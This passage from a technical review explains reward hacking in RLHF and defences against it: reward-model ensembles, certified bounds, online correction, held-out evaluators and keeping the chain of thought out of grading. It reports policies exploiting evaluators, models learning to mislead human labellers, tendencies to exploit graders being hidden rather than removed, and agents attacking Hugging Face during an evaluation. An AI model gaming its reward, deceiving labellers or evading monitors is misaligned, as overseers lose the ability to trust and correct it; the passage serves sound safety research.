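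The quality judge supplies the missing labels, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can end up in the rubric. The attack is also weaker than policy training. A language model tries a handful of flawed responses per prompt and gets feedback through a written memory, whereas a training run reinforces any flaw that works on many prompts at once.

### Ensembles

If a single reward model overrates some responses, several models might be less likely to overrate the same ones. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining $K$ scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023):

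$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_k r_k \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_K)$$

Suppose four models give a response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a fifth gives it 12. The mean is 4.0, so a policy trained on the mean can still exploit the fifth model's error. The worst-case score is 1.9. The variance is 16, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the uncertainty-weighted score is 2.4.

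The worst-case score protects against overrating as long as at least one model does not overrate the output. If five models each independently overrated 1% of outputs, all five would overrate only one output in ten billion. If they always erred together, all five would overrate 1% of outputs.

Real reward models lie in between, because they usually share a pretrained language model and a set of preference data. Suppose each score is $r_k = g + s + e_k$, where $g$ is the true quality, $s$ is an error that all the models share and $e_k$ is the model's own error. Averaging $K$ models reduces the variance of the individual errors to $\mathrm{Var}(e)/K$ but doesn't change $s$. Suppose also that $g$ and each model's total error, $s + e_k$, both have a variance of 1, as in the earlier example of selecting on noise. The table gives the average true quality of the output that best-of-1,000 chooses.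 A perfect evaluator would reach 3.24.

| Reward models averaged | All error individual | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| 50 | 3.21 | 2.64 |

When half of the error is shared, going from five models to fifty helps very little. The uncertainty-weighted score doesn't correct for the shared error either, because the variance between the models depends only on the $e_k$. A response that all of them overrate equally gets no penalty.

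Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that shared errors limit ensembles in practice. Some of their ensembles combined reward models fine-tuned with different random seeds from the same pretrained weights, and others combined models pretrained separately with different seeds. Both kinds did better than single models, and separate pretraining worked better than separate fine-tuning. But neither eliminated reward hacking, and several forms of it persisted because every model in the ensemble had similar error patterns. Separate pretraining can't remove a bias in the preference data that all the models learn from. If people in the data consistently preferred longer answers, every model will probably reward length.

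Pretraining several large models separately is too expensive for most developers, and later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single shared network several small output layers and uses the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with a single reward model, to avoid the memory and computation that full ensembles need. According to a review in *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensembles of LoRA models, which each add a small set of trainable weights to a common network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. That fits the finding about seeds, since models that share fewer weights can differ more in their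 mistakes. The review also describes a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more computation than with a single model.

Experiments with Adv-RM give another reason to doubt penalizing disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues measured how the disagreement between two reward models correlates with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so a penalty there would mostly add noise, but it was −0.70 on their attacker's responses, where strong disagreement was a good sign of low quality. A penalty is therefore least useful at the start of training and could become useful once the policy has moved far from ordinary responses. It is unclear how much disagreement arises in a typical run before quality starts to fall. In their policy training, reward models trained with Adv-RM did at least as well as ensembles that used the mean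 score or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

Adv-RM also depends on an ensemble and has the same weakness. Its attacker earns reward by finding responses that $R_1$ scores high and $R_2$ scores low. If both models overrate flattery, flattering responses earn the attacker no reward and never enter the new training data. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Certified defences

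All of these methods can fail against an attack that nobody tried. A certified defence offers a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will fool the model. A simple version bounds how fast a score can change. If a change of size $d$ moves the score by at most $Ld$, and a rejected response trails the preferred one by $m$ points, then no change smaller than

$$d = \frac{m}{L}$$

can put the rejected response ahead. If replacing one word moves the score by at most half a point and the gap is 3 points, the rejected response can't take the lead in five replacements, whichever words the attacker picks.

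The proof covers every input within some distance of a starting input, a region called a ball. The proof is useful when the starting input's label still applies throughout the ball. Ziegler and colleagues note that adversarial training for images mostly stays within such a ball too. They did not restrict the stories their own attackers could use, because they wanted to rule out any failure that could occur.

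A policy that writes a fresh 500-word response has no graded response nearby. Extending the bound to all 500 words would allow the score to be wrong by up to 250 points, which guarantees nothing. A certificate around the new response would be valid, but it would prove only that similar responses get similar scores. If the response is gibberish with a high score, slightly different gibberish would also score highly. Training on small shifts around known responses, without a certificate, also gave limited protection. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced the success of simple edits only from 93.3% to 89.0%.

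A certificate could regain some use if the developer limited how far each output could be from a reference output. For example, if an image generator had to keep every picture within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one it would have made before training, the bound would cap the increase in any picture's score at $L\epsilon$, including any increase from exploiting the evaluator. The developer would have to enforce that distance for every picture, and the cap would also apply to real improvements.

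## Correcting the evaluator during training and keeping one out of it

Adversarial training repairs an evaluator before a policy trains against it. A developer can instead repair the evaluator while the policy trains, by paying people to grade the policy's latest outputs and correcting the errors they reveal. The developer can also keep a second evaluator out of training, so that the policy gets no reward for fooling it.

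### Labelling what the policy produces now

Online correction repeats four steps:

1. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. People choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer retrains the reward model on these comparisons, often together with earlier ones.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for a limited time, and the cycle starts again.

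If the policy has begun to exploit an error in the reward model, the exploit appears among the samples, people rate it poorly, and the retrained reward model should stop rewarding it. This avoids the label problem because people grade the outputs that the search found. But the developer has to pay people to grade new samples in every round.

| | Adversarial training | Online correction |
|---|---|---|
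| Who searches for errors | A separate attacker | The policy itself |
| Errors the search can find | Any that the attacker can reach, including some the policy never would | Those in the policy's current outputs |
| Source of labels | An assumption, a second model or a program, and sometimes people | People |
| Time of the repair | Before the policy earns reward from the error | After the policy has started to earn reward from it |

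Online correction also has a more modest aim than adversarial training, which tries to lower the evaluator's worst errors. Online correction lowers the evaluator's average error on what the policy writes now, so the evaluator may still give absurd scores to outputs that the policy never produces.

How much can go wrong between two corrections depends on how far the policy moves. Let $\pi_{k-1}$ be the policy whose outputs people have just labelled, $\pi_k$ the policy after the next round, and $e$ the evaluator's error. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the chi-squared limit gives

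$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k-1}}[e] \;\le\; \mathrm{sd}_{\pi_{k-1}}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_{k-1})}$$

Retraining on fresh labels should shrink the standard deviation, and a short round keeps the divergence small.

In the earlier worked example, one output in a million scores 20 but has a true value of −10. Suppose each round can move the policy by a chi-squared divergence of up to 1, the policy uses all of that to make these outputs more likely, and people label 2,000 responses between rounds. The table shows how the error grows over several rounds if the labels never change the evaluator's scores.

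| Rounds completed | Share of the rare class | Average error it causes | Expected number among 2,000 labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.0 | 65 |
| 3 | 21% | 6.3 | 420 |

After one round, the labellers would probably see an example or two while the damage was still negligible. The exploit goes no further if the reward model learns from these that the whole class is bad, but if it learns only that those particular responses are bad, the policy can move on to similar ones. A KL limit gives less warning, because a limit of 1 nat lets the class grow from one in a million to about 9.5% of outputs in a single round.

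### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop four times, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the human labellers. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model, and the reward models it was trained against had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was so weak that the policies could drift hundreds of nats from their starting point. The researchers repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

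They varied three choices that a developer has to make in every round:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to train on | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | All of them did best |
| Reward to optimize | The latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all models so far, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
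| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the last round's policy, or a blend of weights | The original policy was most reliable |

After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had diverged by about 200 nats, and fell below zero. With four rounds, the score stayed positive even at large divergences for every way of combining the comparisons. Using all the comparisons had the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

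Part of that advantage comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons had four times as many as in the first. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a first round with 1,000 is a weak baseline. But the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model with no more data, so labelling the policy's newer outputs must have helped too.

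The improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy had drifted far enough.

Combining reward models from different rounds helped more when the models were larger. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum score across all models so far gave results close to those from using all the comparisons. With 70 million, taking the mean did no better than using the latest model alone.

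Results depended heavily on the policy each round started from. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the bad behaviors they had learned, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had also made their outputs less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the weights of the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but did not fix the seeds that had overoptimized badly.

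Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated labelling assumes that each stage starts where the last one stopped and follows the same curve, so that gains add up. That assumption doesn't fit Wolf and colleagues' best results, which came from discarding the trained policy each time and keeping only the evaluator, improved by training on the policy's outputs. Their best version of online correction is therefore close to adversarial training, in which an ordinary training run acts as the attacker and the outputs it finds are given gold labels.

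Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, the simulated labeller is correct by definition, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the same errors.

### An evaluator that reads the policy's internal state

Retraining a large reward model from scratch every round takes a lot of computation. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally for each token. The researchers had found that hidden states in the policy's later layers were more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

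R2M works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and R2M saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. An added module condenses these into one vector and mixes it with the reward model's own summary of the response. The mix starts out using only the reward model's summary and shifts towards the hidden states during training.
3. After the policy's update, R2M takes the responses with the highest and lowest scores in each group and treats them as the better and worse response.
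4. It updates the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs with the usual comparison loss, plus a term that widens the gaps between scores within a group. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

R2M uses no new labels. Its reward model learns from its own ranking, so it adapts to the policy without an independent check on whether the ranking is right.

This can still help if the errors are random. Suppose the true value and the error are both standard normal, as in the earlier example of selecting on noise. The score then ranks a random pair correctly 75% of the time. It ranks the best-scoring and worst-scoring of four responses correctly about 89% of the time, so the pairs that R2M selects are ranked more accurately than average. Training on these pairs does harm when the error is an exploit, because a response from the rare class, with a score of 20, would score highest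 in nearly any group and the update would reinforce the error.

The table shows win rates for policies trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the others in its group. The chat win rates are corrected for length.

| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
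| Chat, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia (2.8 billion) | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring layer improved on ordinary training for chat but lowered the win rate on summaries by 8.4 points, though Huang and colleagues describe it as an improvement. Training a reward model on its own rankings can therefore go wrong. R2M avoided this, and the reward model's accuracy on a test set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. The Llama policy's answers were also shorter than with the frozen reward model, so longer answers don't explain its wins.

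The chat experiments started from the same Skywork reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish. The R2M policies drifted further from their starting point than the ordinary policies did, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy moved in the right direction without exploiting the evaluator. The final win rates support this, but the chat runs scored only 51,200 responses, about a sixth as many as Tamber and colleagues' runs. Longer runs that tracked an independent measure of quality would be a better test.

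### Does a weak evaluator only cost more labels?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which Adam Gleave and co-authors published at FAR.AI in 2023, argues that alignment methods will fail if the system in training can exploit its helper models. The post accepts that training the evaluator alongside the policy is a major advantage because it gives the evaluator a chance to correct its errors. But it points out that language-model reward models have given high scores to gibberish despite repeated retraining, which is why developers need the KL penalty. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) still expects future AI training to optimize one "student" model against the output of a "teacher".

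Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on the 2023 post. He argued that ordinary online training doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model. The reward model only has to capture people's preferences about the policy's current outputs, and each batch of human feedback allows a little more optimization before the next. A less robust reward model needs new batches more often, so poor robustness lowers sample efficiency, and the developer needs more human labels for the same improvement. He thought sample efficiency was improving as models grew and expected commercial incentives to improve it further. He thought the same reasoning applied to debate and other kinds of scalable oversight.

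Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary training with human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one exploit to another and never converge, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. They still disagreed about the number of labels, the speed of correction and what a policy learns from being rewarded for an exploit.

Greenblatt also assumed low stakes, where a few bad outputs before the next correction do little harm. This assumption is less safe for agents that can act on the outside world. For example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and labeling their actions afterward could not undo the break-in.

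#### The number of labels

Gleave worried that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially. Suppose an exploit has 20 features that can each take two forms. If the reward model learns from each label to reject one form of one feature, a few dozen labels could be enough. If it learns to reject only a single combination, the developer needs about a million. In that case, Gleave wrote, the developer might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human feedback. He saw no reason why the implicit adversarial training in online correction should work better than explicit adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable.

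Later experiments have mixed results. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds against KataGo, correct labels were readily available, yet each new opponent still won with a slightly different ring. This looks like the resource-intensive case. But KataGo did learn to beat the opponent it had just trained against, which is the local robustness Greenblatt was asking for. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick, another soon replaced it. The corrections to Zhao and colleagues' judge did generalize, since it learned to reject ten empty answers that its new training data didn't contain.

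Larger models may help, as Greenblatt expected. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models held up better against policy training. Size has not brought a similar benefit against direct attacks, but this matters less if the evaluator only has to withstand the policy. Gleave responded to the trend by saying that people mostly see the tasks on which training with human feedback succeeds, and that the number of labels needed may depend heavily on the task.

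Nobody seems to have measured how the number of labels grows with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the policy. Bukharin and colleagues, whose Adv-RM method attacks a reward model before training, say the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long a policy takes to start hacking it. The time between necessary corrections would measure the same thing, so comparing it across models of different sizes would test Greenblatt's prediction.

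Greenblatt also mentioned Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and thought it should remove the problem for ordinary training. Gleave suspected that DPO only made the problem implicit, because its objective is derived from the same KL-penalized reward. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, later published scaling laws for overoptimization in this family of methods, so overoptimization remained a concern even without a separate reward model.

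#### Corrections that come too late

Gleave expected developers to collect labels during training, but not quickly enough or in large enough numbers to prevent hacking. He thought they would need more labels when systems had to exceed human performance. Training with human feedback currently selects abilities a model learned in pretraining, he argued, and teaching new ones takes many more steps. Greenblatt doubted that exceeding human performance would require teaching new abilities. Predicting text written by people may require more ability than those people had, so a pretrained model might already have superhuman skills.

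In most of Wang and colleagues' runs with planted preferences, the shortcut spread substantially within 100 steps once hacking began. At two minutes a step, 100 steps would take a little over three hours, and few labelling teams could find, grade and return enough examples in that time. A developer can pause the run while people work, but only after noticing the problem. The goblin habit in one OpenAI model spread to another before OpenAI found the cause.

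Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that correcting the reward model too late does lasting damage, because the policies that continued training after overoptimizing did not recover even against a better reward model. Gleave had proposed a remedy in which the developer trains the policy on the current reward model, collects human feedback on the result, and uses it to correct the reward model. The developer then returns the policy to its last checkpoint and repeats that stretch of training, moving on only when people approve of the result. The reward model can have errors at first, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working. If the two attempts produce very different policies, the earlier reward model probably had an error that the first policy exploited.

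Wolf and colleagues reset to the original policy instead of the last checkpoint, so their success is only indirect support. Resets also multiply the computation and labels needed. Gleave thought this increase would be a useful measure of how much a weak evaluator burdens a developer.

#### Rewarding a policy for cheating

Gleave worried mainly about what the policy learns before the correction. If training rewards undesirable behaviour for a while and the developer then penalizes it, further training might remove the part of the network that produced it, or might make that part better at avoiding detection. Greenblatt thought that occasional training on exploits would have little effect on how a model behaves elsewhere. He also expected reward model hacks to appear early, because finding them doesn't take much intelligence, so developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

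Later measurements by Højmark and colleagues give Gleave's worry some support. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests made it much more responsive to what it believed its grader preferred, beyond teaching it a few tricks. But this result comes from deliberate training on exploits, so it is weak evidence about a model that hacks its reward briefly and is then corrected.

It is hard to tell whether correcting the evaluator removes a model's tendency to exploit it or only hides that tendency, as OpenAI found with o3's reasoning about its grader. Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit would avoid this problem, because it would discard the policy that learned the bad behaviour.

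### Labellers who are fooled

Greenblatt's argument requires people to recognize the policy's errors. He said so himself and treated it as a separate problem from the robustness of the reward model. Suppose the labellers' judgement of an output is $h = g + b$, where $g$ is the true quality and $b$ is their own error. Retraining on their labels moves the reward model towards $h$. Its error can then be split as

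$$r_\phi - g = (r_\phi - h) + b$$

Online correction shrinks only the difference $r_\phi - h$. If the policy finds outputs for which $b$ is large, the labellers overrate them too, and retraining makes the reward model score them even higher.

FAR.AI's post mentions a robot that learned to look as though it was grasping an object without doing so, because the people judging it couldn't see the difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports a similar effect in language models. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. Training with human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

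Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more mistakes, but developers who need many thousands of labels can't spend much time on each one either. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the task and the budget.

Scalable oversight is the usual proposal for such tasks, but FAR.AI objects in its post that the method does not protect against outputs that fool both the person and the assisting model. Gleave added that once inputs are too complex for people to judge, people can no longer supply the corrective labels that let ordinary training tolerate errors.

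Gleave also suggested that the assisting model might avoid this by learning to answer "I don't know" whenever a person would, including on outputs designed to deceive it. The oversight procedure could then try to resolve those cases. The assisting model would need to notice that an output is deceptive, but it wouldn't need to know the right answer. He thought this was probably easier than judging every output correctly, though researchers still can't reliably detect adversarial examples.

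### Evaluators that supply no reward

An evaluator kept out of the training signal might be a separate judge, a set of tests written by attackers, or an interpretability tool that examines the policy's internal computations. FAR.AI's post recommends that the policy be unable to query such an evaluator and that developers not feed its results back into training.

Training against a test can defeat the test more than it fixes the weakness. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 that adversarial training on small changes to images can produce a classifier that resists the attack used in training but still fails on adversarial examples made for another model. Similarly, training a policy to have internal representations that an interpretability tool can read might produce representations that look right when viewed with the tool while the real computation happens elsewhere. Training changes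 the weights, so there is pressure toward this result even if the policy has little direct control over them and no wish to fool anyone.

#### How selection leaks pressure

A simple model shows how much selection pressure a developer can put on a held-out evaluator by abandoning runs that fail it. Suppose the evaluator passes every good policy and 5% of bad ones, and that training runs are independent. The developer either gives up if the first run fails or keeps starting new runs until a policy passes.

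| Share of runs that produce a good policy | Chance of releasing a bad policy after one attempt | Chance if the developer repeats until one passes | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 31% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 83% | 17 |

The evaluator never gives a reward in this model, and it is equally accurate in every row. When good policies are rare, repeating the run until a policy passes mostly finds policies that fool the check. As with best-of-n, choosing among $m$ policies makes any particular kind of bad policy at most $m$ times as likely to be released.

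This is far less pressure than training applies, since a run like Tamber and colleagues' queries its reward model about 330,000 times. But this model of repeated attempts assumes the developer changes nothing between them. A developer who adjusts the training after each failure might make good policies more common, or might only make bad ones better at passing, and can't tell which from the verdict alone. It would help to set the number of attempts in advance, find out why a policy failed before trying again, and save another evaluator for a single final check.

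#### Errors that both evaluators share

A held-out evaluator can share errors with the training evaluator, as members of an ensemble do, so a policy that learns to exploit the training evaluator may also fool the held-out one, even if no information about it leaks into training. FAR.AI's post therefore suggests using several held-out evaluators of different kinds, such as adversarial testing alongside interpretability. If a failure on any one of them counts as a warning, the developer is warned unless the policy fools them all. Averaging their verdicts would lose this benefit, and a capable system could still combine tricks aimed at several evaluators in one output.

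A policy that reasons about how developers will check it could also try to fool a held-out evaluator without receiving its scores. In its post, FAR.AI expects this to be difficult because the policy would know only part of the evaluator's design and couldn't learn by trial and error.

#### Keeping the chain of thought out of the grade

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, can serve as held-out evidence. If graders scored it, training would reward reasoning that looks acceptable, and a monitor would later be checking text the policy had learned to write for an evaluator. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought.

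This removes the direct reward for disguising the reasoning, but training still affects the reasoning because it produces the answer that the graders score. Ways of thinking that lead to higher-scoring answers become more common, and a habit of leaving certain things out of the answer could spread to the reasoning. A developer who rejects a model because its chain of thought looks suspicious also applies the selection pressure described above, even though no grader has read the chain of thought.
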